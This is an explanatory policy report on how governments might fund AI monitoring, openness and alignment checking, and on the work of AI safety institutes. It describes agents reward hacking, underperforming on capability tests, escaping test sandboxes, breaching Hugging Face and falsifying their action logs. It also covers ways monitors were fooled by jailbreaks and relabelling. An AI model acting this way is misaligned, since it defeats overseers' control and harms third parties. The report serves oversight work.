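# Government investment in AI monitoring, model openness and alignment checking, and the role of AI safety institutes

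## What governments are being asked to pay for

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches the risks they pose. Most of this work concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models about as capable as the best at the time. The few companies that build these models also do much of the testing, decide when a model is ready for release, and often use it in their own work before anyone outside has seen it.

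Advocates of a larger public role want governments to pay for monitoring how companies build and use advanced AI, opening models to outside inspection, and checking whether models pursue their intended goals. By August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was also asking American policymakers to give the US testing centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

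### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a very large neural network, made of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and together the weights determine what the model does. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It measures how far the model's output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Researchers understand the inner workings of these networks poorly, so a developer can have every weight in a model and still be unable to predict how it will behave.

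The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first gather data, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. Next, they pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason so few companies do it.

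Pre-training produces a base model, which has picked up a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. Developers then refine it in post-training, partly through further imitation of a smaller set of well-chosen examples and partly through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. In reinforcement learning, each answer the model produces receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks the score reflects which answers people prefer, while for mathematics and computer code a program can often check whether the answer is right. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Since early 2025, post-training has become more important, as has letting a model write out its reasoning in a long "chain of thought" before it answers.

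In the fourth stage, developers build the model into a product, adding a chat window, web access or filters that block harmful requests. They then deploy it, either internally for the company's own use or externally. A company that deploys externally either sells access and keeps the weights on its own servers or publishes the weights for anyone to download. A model whose weights are published is called an open-weight model.

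The sixth stage, updating, continues for as long as the product is in use, which is a problem for anyone who pays for tests. Researchers at Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute have warned that small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably. Kore and Dhawan conclude from this, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (2025), that a test of one version may be irrelevant to the next.

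The same model can serve as a chatbot or as an agent, which acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps. Developers surround the model with software that gives it a goal, carries out the action it proposes, returns the result and prompts the model for the next action, until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck. An agent's error may be a deleted file or a payment to the wrong account, rather than a chatbot's bad sentence, which the reader may ignore.

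Agents are also harder to examine. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate them, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent booking a flight. A tester who checks only whether the flight was booked can miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it.

### Three questions about one model

Suppose a company finishes training a coding agent in January and uses it for internal research for three months before selling it.

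Monitoring means continually observing what companies are building and how they are using it, since a single examination goes out of date. A government that paid for monitoring would learn in January that the agent existed, what work it was doing and what permissions it had, such as the right to edit the company's training code. At present a government could easily know none of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outsiders know little about how developers build, protect and test most advanced models, and least about those deployed internally.

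Openness concerns who can see the model. The company might publish the weights, let a few inspectors study them on its premises, hand over the agent's activity logs, or issue only a short document. It has some legitimate reasons for holding back, such as protecting trade secrets. Published weights also can't be recalled, and people who download them can remove the protections more easily. A government may well want companies to show more to inspectors without showing more to the public.

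Alignment checking assesses which action an AI agent will take when its permissions allow several.

Funding work on one of these questions does not answer the others. Complete logs of three uneventful months would show that an AI agent did no harm in the situations it met, but it could still do harm in a different assignment. Full access to a model's weights gives an inspector the material for an alignment check, but the inspector still has to carry it out. People outside a company cannot check a model that the company has not disclosed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) accordingly includes both monitoring AI development and alignment research in its mission.

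### Alignment, capability and safeguards

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues the goals and respects the limits that its developer and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment more broadly, as a model's propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. That definition is hard to apply because these groups want different things and no model can satisfy them all. Testers usually check only whether a model behaves as its developer and users intended.

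Training by reward can produce misalignment without malice or a programming error when the reward is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wanted. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made the model better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but did not make it right more often. The evaluators could see only how correct an answer appeared, so training rewarded answers that looked correct. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from a good reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, a problem that its earlier performance had not revealed.

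Alignment is separate from capability, which is what a model can do at its best. It is also separate from safeguards, which are measures that stop people from misusing a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. One way to tell a safeguard failure from an alignment failure is to check whether someone asked for the harmful action. If a criminal asks for malicious software and the model supplies it, the safeguards have failed. If a company asks an agent to tidy a database and the agent switches off the log that would have recorded its mistakes, alignment has failed, because nobody asked for that.

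Alignment overlaps somewhat with safeguards against misuse. Developers train refusal into the same weights as everything else the model learns, and a model that drops its developer's limits whenever a user pushes hard enough is arguably misaligned too. Still, the AI Security Institute treats the two as separate research areas. It adds a third, called control, which covers how to oversee a model and limit the damage even if the model is somewhat misaligned.

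An evaluator can learn little about a model's capability from a refusal, because a model may decline a task whether or not it could do it. Developers therefore often give the American testing centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency that houses the centre. Testing these versions can show what the model is able to do. It cannot show how well the public version resists misuse, and it does not settle how the model behaves when nobody is asking for anything harmful.

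### A network attack on request

A result from April 2026 shows how easily these things are confused. AISI had built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" and tested whether models could take it over. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced that month, was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026).

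Even as a measure of capability, the result has limits, most of which AISI pointed out itself. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. The model did not finish a second simulated network, which was built around industrial equipment. There were also only ten attempts, and by the usual statistical standard, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. However, performance was still improving when the attempts reached their computing limit, so a better-funded attacker might do better.

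The test does not show whether the model would attack a network unasked, because AISI directed it to attack and gave it access to the network. The model did what its users intended, which in that setting is aligned behaviour. A model that breaks into systems whenever doing so offers a short cut could get the same score as one that never does so without an instruction.

A little arithmetic makes the gap plainer. The chance that an agent carries out a successful attack nobody asked for is the product of two numbers:

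P(unasked attack succeeds) = P(agent attempts it unasked) × P(attempt succeeds)

AISI's test gives a rough estimate, about 0.3, of the chance that an attempted attack on an undefended network succeeds. It doesn't estimate how likely a model is to attempt one. If a model never attempts an attack, there will be no successful attacks, however skilled it is. But suppose, as an invented example, that an agent attempts an attack once in every 100,000 runs where it has the chance. Over a million such runs, a company should expect ten attempts and, against networks as weak as AISI's, about three successes. Capability therefore matters to the alignment question because it indicates how much damage a rare bad choice could do. To estimate how often a model attempts attacks, testers need a different experiment, in which the model has an ordinary job and an attack is possible, but nobody has suggested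 one.

Capability testing can also depend on alignment checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being given information that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. A low score may therefore understate what a model can do, so evaluators need some confidence in the model's alignment before trusting the score.

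### Where the institutes came from

Britain set up a taskforce on frontier models in April 2023, and Kore and Dhawan trace all the AI safety institutes back to it. In November of that year Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, and Japan followed in early 2024. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* describes all three as technical government bodies without regulatory powers. Governments launched an international network of institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyber-attacks, not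 on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, which Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* presents as a sharp break with the previous administration's approach. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This second renaming changed less, since the duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those in the U.S. Department of Commerce's 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* almost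 word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Government funding for this work became a pressing question in 2026 because models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing and pressure on governments to respond grew, as AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026). The American government was badly placed to respond. In November, the Associated Press found that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that the government's ability to check AI systems independently had not kept up with their capabilities.

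## Monitoring how AI systems are built and used inside companies

With enough patience, an inspector can learn what an ordinary program does by reading its source code, but the code for a frontier model reveals surprisingly little about how the model behaves. Training sets the model's weights, so the developer's code would look much the same whether the finished model was honest or deceptive. The difference comes from which examples the model saw and which of its actions were rewarded.

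In 2026, OpenAI discovered that an agent in training had cheated on a task to recreate a software package. The agent found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its answer and received a high reward, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Reading the code would not have revealed the cheating, because no programmer had written an instruction to cheat. The evidence was in the log of the agent's actions and its score.

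A monitor therefore has to work from records of training and use, most of which only the developer holds. Even a complete set might not show how a model will behave. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, contrasts frontier models with a statistical tool that some American courts use to predict reoffending. That tool is opaque because its vendor keeps the method secret, so forced disclosure would largely fix the problem. Access to a frontier model's weights and training logs doesn't resolve its opacity in the same way, partly because recent models can detect a test and adjust their behaviour. The records can still show a good deal, and some are much easier to get than others.

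### Computing power

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development for outsiders to see, because the chips for a big training run fill large buildings that use a lot of electricity. The developer knows how much computing a training run used, and if it rents the chips, the cloud company knows roughly how much too.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can make a good estimate. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. (The weights are also called parameters.) That gives a rule of thumb:

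training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the sum is

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it gives the developer of such a model extra duties. This model's training computation was 10% below that threshold, and training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would take it above.

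A job of this size would be hard to hide from the owner of the chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for recent hardware, 10,000 chips would need about 26 days. The owner would see a customer using 10,000 chips for most of a month, but wouldn't know what the customer was training.

According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the main reason for using such thresholds is that a company knows before training how much computing it plans to use. A government would rather regulate according to what a model can do, but people often discover that only after training or even after release. A threshold also exempts small developers. Belfield suggests adding requirements in stages, with companies first notifying the government of large training runs and later submitting a risk assessment before starting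 one. Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the biggest data centres. One proposed check sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use.

Much of this remains a proposal. Belfield hoped to extend the American reporting rule, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but that rule came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

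The threshold also misses some things, of which training by reward is probably the most important. Suppose the developer of the model above then trains it on 2 trillion tokens of its own answers. Producing each token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes about 6, so this stage adds 8 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.6 × 10^24 operations. That brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The EU counts cumulative training computation, so the model should be in scope, but a regulator who worked only from its size and pre-training text would place it below the threshold.

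Even a correct total of training operations doesn't show which behavior the training rewarded. A developer could spend the same 1.6 × 10^24 operations on mathematics problems or on tasks that an agent can pass by tampering with the test. The total also excludes the computing a model uses after training to write out long reasoning before an answer, although this reasoning can make it considerably more capable. As Belfield acknowledges, the approach depends on progress continuing to come from ever-larger training runs. Better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken it. A threshold is a reasonable way to decide which companies to question, but it has little use beyond that.

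### Training tasks and rewards

Usually only the developer has the material a model learned from. For pre-training, this is a vast body of text, which an inspector could search for content such as instructions for making weapons. The records of training by reward are probably a better guide to how an agent will behave. They include the tasks, the programs or models that score the answers, transcripts of the attempts, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An inspector with access could check a random sample of tasks to see whether an agent can get a high score by cheating.

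Checkpoints saved during training are useful because they can reveal a fault that is no longer visible in the finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may start to pursue a hidden aim partway through training and then learn to describe its reasoning innocuously, so that the finished version shows no trace of the problem.

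Developers check their own training tasks, with mixed results. Anthropic has models score tasks for any incentive to seek power, and its staff review the highest-scoring ones. The company has acknowledged that it hasn't measured how well this process works and that it didn't catch every bad task before training on it. It also reported a configuration error that let the model's working notes affect its reward in 8% of training episodes, which may teach a model to write notes that look good. Charnock and colleagues take these examples from Anthropic's own publications. The examples don't show that Anthropic is more careless than its rivals, because a company that checked less carefully would have fewer problems to report.

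### Models at work inside the company

If a company finishes a coding agent in January, the most basic record of it would be an entry in a list of the models the company uses internally, with each model's tasks and permissions. Such a list matters more for internal agents than for ordinary office programs because the agents may have access to model weights, the company's product code and its safety tests, and some can start training runs themselves.

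Software companies already have a good record of code changes, because their version-control systems store each change with its author and date. If the company marks which changes came from agents, an inspector can check whether the January agent ever edited the code that trains, tests or monitors it. The company's records of computing use are also useful, because an agent that obtained spare computing power could keep running without anyone's knowledge. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track internal use.

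An agent's action log is the most detailed record of what it did. It lists the commands the agent ran, the results it got back and often its written reasoning. No staff could read all of these logs, so developers have other models read them and flag anything suspicious. The most capable monitors are expensive to run on everything, so developers tend to use cheaper ones widely and save the most capable for riskier work.

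A harmful action can get past this arrangement because its log never reaches a monitor, because the monitor misses it, or because nobody acts on the warning. METR found the first two failures at Anthropic in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the company's monitors. Changing one software setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitors were likely to skip it. The monitors also missed agents launched by other agents, a bug that Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours. Simple jailbreaks, text that tricks a model into dropping its instructions, reliably fooled the monitors even after a warning about the attack.

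It is harder for outsiders to judge whether people act on warnings, and METR's account of its visit to Anthropic does not mention testing this. Anthropic has said it hasn't extensively evaluated the stages where a system summarises the flags and humans review them. This turned out to be a serious weakness at OpenAI.

### What developers have to report

A government doesn't receive most of these records. What it gets by law is mainly documents that the company writes about itself.

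The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers of models above the 10^25 line must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, which describes how the company identifies and manages severe risks, and have suitable outside evaluators test their models.

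California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use more directly. Large developers must publish a framework that covers it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the general reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by also requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

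SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own safety framework, but each company decides how much its framework promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many of the commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which makes it hard to tell when a company has broken them.

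The scoring involved a lot of judgement, and it measured what companies had written rather than what they did, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Regulators have the same problem. If a company's framework is vague and nobody outside can see its logs, a regulator can't tell whether the company is careful. Stelling and colleagues also found that a company adopting the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, which suggests that companies could make firmer promises.

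### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessments are meant to avoid this dependence on what companies write. Independent evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with about the same access as an employee doing similar work. Other industries have long done this. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and federal inspectors must be present throughout slaughter at meat plants.

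Charnock and colleagues argue for doing the same with frontier AI. Their main reason is that some risks depend on the company's live systems, and a copy built for outsiders may not match them. One example is the software setting that METR found at Anthropic, which METR considered very hard to spot without knowing how Anthropic's systems worked. On-site evaluators can also ask engineers in person when something looks strange. Letting them use a locked-down laptop in the company's building may be safer for the company than giving them sensitive access over the internet. If something goes wrong, the investigators already have their passes and know the systems.

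The paper recommends that assessments cover at least three areas, because all are central to the risks of internal use and hard to examine from outside. Evaluators would check whether monitors cover what agents do and whether staff act on the warnings. They would test the restrictions on agents, for instance by having a capable model try to escape from its sandbox, the isolated computer in which it is supposed to work. They would also assess the alignment of the models, including checkpoints from partway through training, and whether today's methods will still work on the next models. METR's pilot dealt mainly with monitoring. Nobody appears to have tried an embedded assessment of agents' restrictions, which may be the hardest for companies to accept because it exposes their security arrangements.

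The rest of the paper is about terms. It works through seven questions that evaluators and developers would need to settle.

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | At least monitoring, agents' restrictions and alignment |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with access equal to that of comparable employees |
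| How long do they stay? | Continuously, with flexible-length reviews as a stopgap |
| When do they look more closely? | After serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Written terms, agreed beforehand, on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow rights for the company to redact |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body; later, a government body if these fail |

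Continuous access is the most demanding of these recommendations, and the argument for it is fairly strong. Companies constantly change their models, tools and monitors, so a good report from March may be out of date by June. A scheduled visit also gives a company time to prepare. The drawback is that inspectors and company staff who share an office for months may grow reluctant to criticise each other. Nuclear and banking regulators address this with rotation or limits on later employment, but rotation would be difficult in AI because few people are qualified.

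In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was committing to embedded evaluators regardless of what others did. He promised a review team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, though Charnock and colleagues describe only Anthropic's arrangement as ongoing. The two completed assessments they could point to that month, METR's three weeks at Anthropic and a six-day investigation at OpenAI, both came before these promises.

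The value of the promises depends on the details. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact commercially sensitive material, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. This distinction is sensible, though a finding can easily be both commercially sensitive and unfavourable. No law requires either company to carry out its promises, or to continue after a bad report.

### The Hugging Face attack

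The investigation at OpenAI followed an attack that is a useful test case for all these kinds of monitoring. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents worked in separate sandboxes and were not supposed to reach the internet or each other. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found that they could leave messages in a piece of shared software, and got onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

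The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most already had the correct answers through cheating, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got them, and they were searching for a way to fool that check. They achieved nothing by it, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check.

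Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the episode from the logs for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. The logs also contained some of the agents' reasoning. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task but carried on, and OpenAI found others that refused to join.

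The logs were very informative afterwards, but they weren't complete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the log show a different command from the one they ran. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but agents may be able to edit the log that a monitor relies on.

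The investigation had limits. OpenAI set the dates and questions in scope and could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the work. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. To their credit, the investigators disclose that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some judgement calls in the drafting. They stand by their conclusions, but this influence shows the weakness of relying on companies to invite investigators in.

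The more important question for anyone funding monitoring is whether it would have revealed the attack in time. A computing threshold would not have. With one, a government might have learned that OpenAI had trained a large internal model, but not how the model's agents were behaving in a test.

Incident reports come after the event, and the law might not have required one for the Hugging Face breach. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the EU's reporting rules because the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises the same doubt about the internal model that carried out most of the attack. But about 5% of the agents were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, so the exemption may not cover the whole attack.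 California's law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and a separate clause on models that deceive their developers applies only if there is a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Training records would have given the earliest warning. An agent first left a note for other agents on May 12, during a training run two months before the attack. When OpenAI later reviewed a run that contributed to the internal model, it found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common as training went on. OpenAI knew what to look for by then, but an evaluator could reasonably ask for monthly figures showing whether agents are probing their test environment more often.

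Live monitoring of the agents' logs probably offered the best chance of stopping the attack itself. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, and used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It had reported that less than 0.1% of internal traffic went unmonitored, but it was not running the monitors on these cybersecurity tests, where agents had reduced safeguards and instructions to break into systems. Very high overall coverage can still leave out the activity that most needs monitoring.

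OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it comes from a test OpenAI ran on its own system after studying the incident, and METR did not check the claim.

Alerts are also useful only if staff act on them. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. Axios reported that a security tool raised an alarm on June 27, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network, and that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared software. The security team rebuilt it, which wiped the board, but the people leading that response didn't know what the other team had seen in May. The tests resumed, and within hours the agents had a new board.

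OpenAI therefore had enough information to act weeks before Hugging Face suffered any harm, but it had no monitors on the riskiest tests and no rule for when to stop. It has since required monitoring for all training by reward and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules are sound as written, and an embedded evaluator could check whether staff follow them, including overnight. An evaluator who had been there in June might well have asked why the cybersecurity tests were exempt from monitoring, since METR had found gaps of this kind at Anthropic, though OpenAI might not have listened.

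Anthropic and Meta have had the same problem as OpenAI. Both disclosed within weeks that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

### Trade secrets, staff privacy and the volume of logs

Companies' main objection is that monitors would learn their secrets. The concern is legitimate because training methods are valuable and an evaluator may later work for a competitor. Most of the remedies are familiar from other industries. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, limits on what leaves the building and a waiting period before evaluators can join a rival. They note that an evaluator bound by a waiting period might pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to leave for a competitor. Showing evaluators a sample of training tasks also reveals much less than showing them the full set.

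Secrecy limits what the public learns even when an assessment goes ahead. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. METR had to paraphrase some of the others. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers can't get much more assurance than that without seeing the original.

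Companies that invite evaluators in also take a legal risk, because the findings may become evidence against them. When the American bank Capital One hired a consultant to investigate a data breach, a court ordered it to hand over the report. Rivals that refuse evaluation avoid this risk, which is a fair objection to voluntary schemes and a reason to require every large developer to take part.

Staff privacy gets less attention, partly because the most useful logs record what AI agents do. But evaluators may also want to read internal messages and attend meetings, where they will come across personal matters and disputes unrelated to safety. Employees who know this may censor themselves or talk elsewhere, so the evaluator intrudes on their privacy and learns less. It seems sensible to start with the agents' logs and the monitoring systems, use interviews to understand them, and ask for staff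 messages only when a particular incident calls for it.

The hardest problem is the volume of logs. Küsters argues that reasoning monitors offer little practical protection, because spotting bad behaviour in one log is very different from raising a useful alarm across millions. Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs a month, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 80% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless runs will produce 80 real warnings and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers would read about 125 false alarms for each real warning, and on a busy night they might dismiss a real one, much as OpenAI's staff did in June.

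Still, Küsters probably goes too far. A company can send the flags to a second, stronger monitor and give priority to agents with dangerous permissions. It can also look for patterns across runs, which makes hundreds of agents writing to the same place much easier to notice than one agent's odd remark.

Investigating afterwards is also slow and expensive. OpenAI and METR planned two days on site but needed six. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has acknowledged a full inquiry into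 the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months. A government that wants to do this work itself will need analysts, a large computing budget and, preferably, a model that was not involved in the incident to read the logs.

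## Openness: published weights, disclosure and access for inspectors

People use "openness" to describe arrangements that differ in what they disclose and to whom. METR's investigators read logs at OpenAI that the public cannot see. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download its models but does not release its training data.

Openness can mean three things. A company can publish a model's weights, which gives everyone a working copy. It can disclose information about how it made and tested the model. Or it can let chosen inspectors use the model and read its records in confidence. A company can do any of these without the others.

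### A downloadable model and an inspected one

In April 2026 the US testing centre, then called CAISI, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro. It could download the weights and run the model on cloud chips without asking DeepSeek for anything. By DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind.

The difference came mostly from tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. On SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, a coding test that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. V4 Pro could have trained on the public test questions, DeepSeek could have reported only its best results, or the model could cope badly with unfamiliar tasks. Searching the training data for the public test questions would help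 to decide between these explanations, but only DeepSeek could do that, so CAISI couldn't fully explain the gap.

If a company kept its model closed but gave Britain's AISI full access to everything, including the weights, training data, internal test results and staff, AISI could run that search, but nobody else could repeat it. The public would learn only what AISI was free to publish, and outsiders would struggle to spot its testers' mistakes. The company could also withdraw its cooperation, and the terms of British access came into dispute in 2026.

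Access for inspectors would be more useful to a government that wants to know whether a particular model is dangerous, while published weights would be more useful to researchers who want to check each other's work. In either case, customers and other governments would still need disclosure to learn much about how the company made the model.

### What published weights allow

Anyone with a model's weights can record its internal computations as it answers, change them to see what happens, or train the model further, none of which a chat window permits. They can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version, because the developer can't alter or retire a downloaded copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists this stability among the benefits of open weights, along with private use that sends no data to the developer. Some of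 AISI's own safety research depends on open weights.

Publishing a model's weights still leaves a good deal hidden. The weights don't include a list of the texts the model was trained on or the actions that training rewarded. Unless the developer also publishes checkpoints from earlier in training, outsiders can't see how an unwanted behavior developed. They also can't learn from the weights about more capable models the company may be using internally, or what other people do with copies they download.

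Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. A developer that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse, improve its filters, ban a customer or withdraw the model. These measures depend on requests passing through the developer's servers, so they don't work on a copy that runs on someone else's computer. The published weights do include the effects of refusal training, but a user can often remove them with some further training. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks from AISI's testers, who got round the refusals without any further training by asking again.

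Testers need to examine an open-weight model before release, because a company that finds a problem after publishing the weights cannot recall them. If testing delays publication by three months, the company can still publish afterwards. The tests should include versions that the testers have deliberately retrained to be dangerous, since somebody else may do the same.

### How far the open models are behind

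If open models trail the best closed ones by a year, defenders have a year to prepare before anyone can download today's most dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, AISI tried to measure this delay for cyber-attack capabilities. For each open model, it found a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

AISI tested models on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on full attacks against simulated networks. Models had five attempts at each narrow task. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight called for an expert. The simulated networks included "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate network that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over. Each model had ten attempts at that network.

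The best open model was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on the narrow tasks and got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, almost seven months older, on the simulated network. AISI therefore estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

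DeepSeek V4 Pro fits that range less well. It was five months behind on the narrow tasks but more than seven months behind on the simulated network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released seven months earlier that wasn't the best of its time.

The comparison has other limits. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It used only a few simulated networks, again without active defenders, and gives that evidence less weight. The tests covered only cyber skills. The figures for 2025 come from internal tests that AISI hasn't published in full, so outsiders can't easily check how much the gap has narrowed.

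AISI measured how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now, not how long open models will take to reach the current frontier, which jumped in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) overstates the result.

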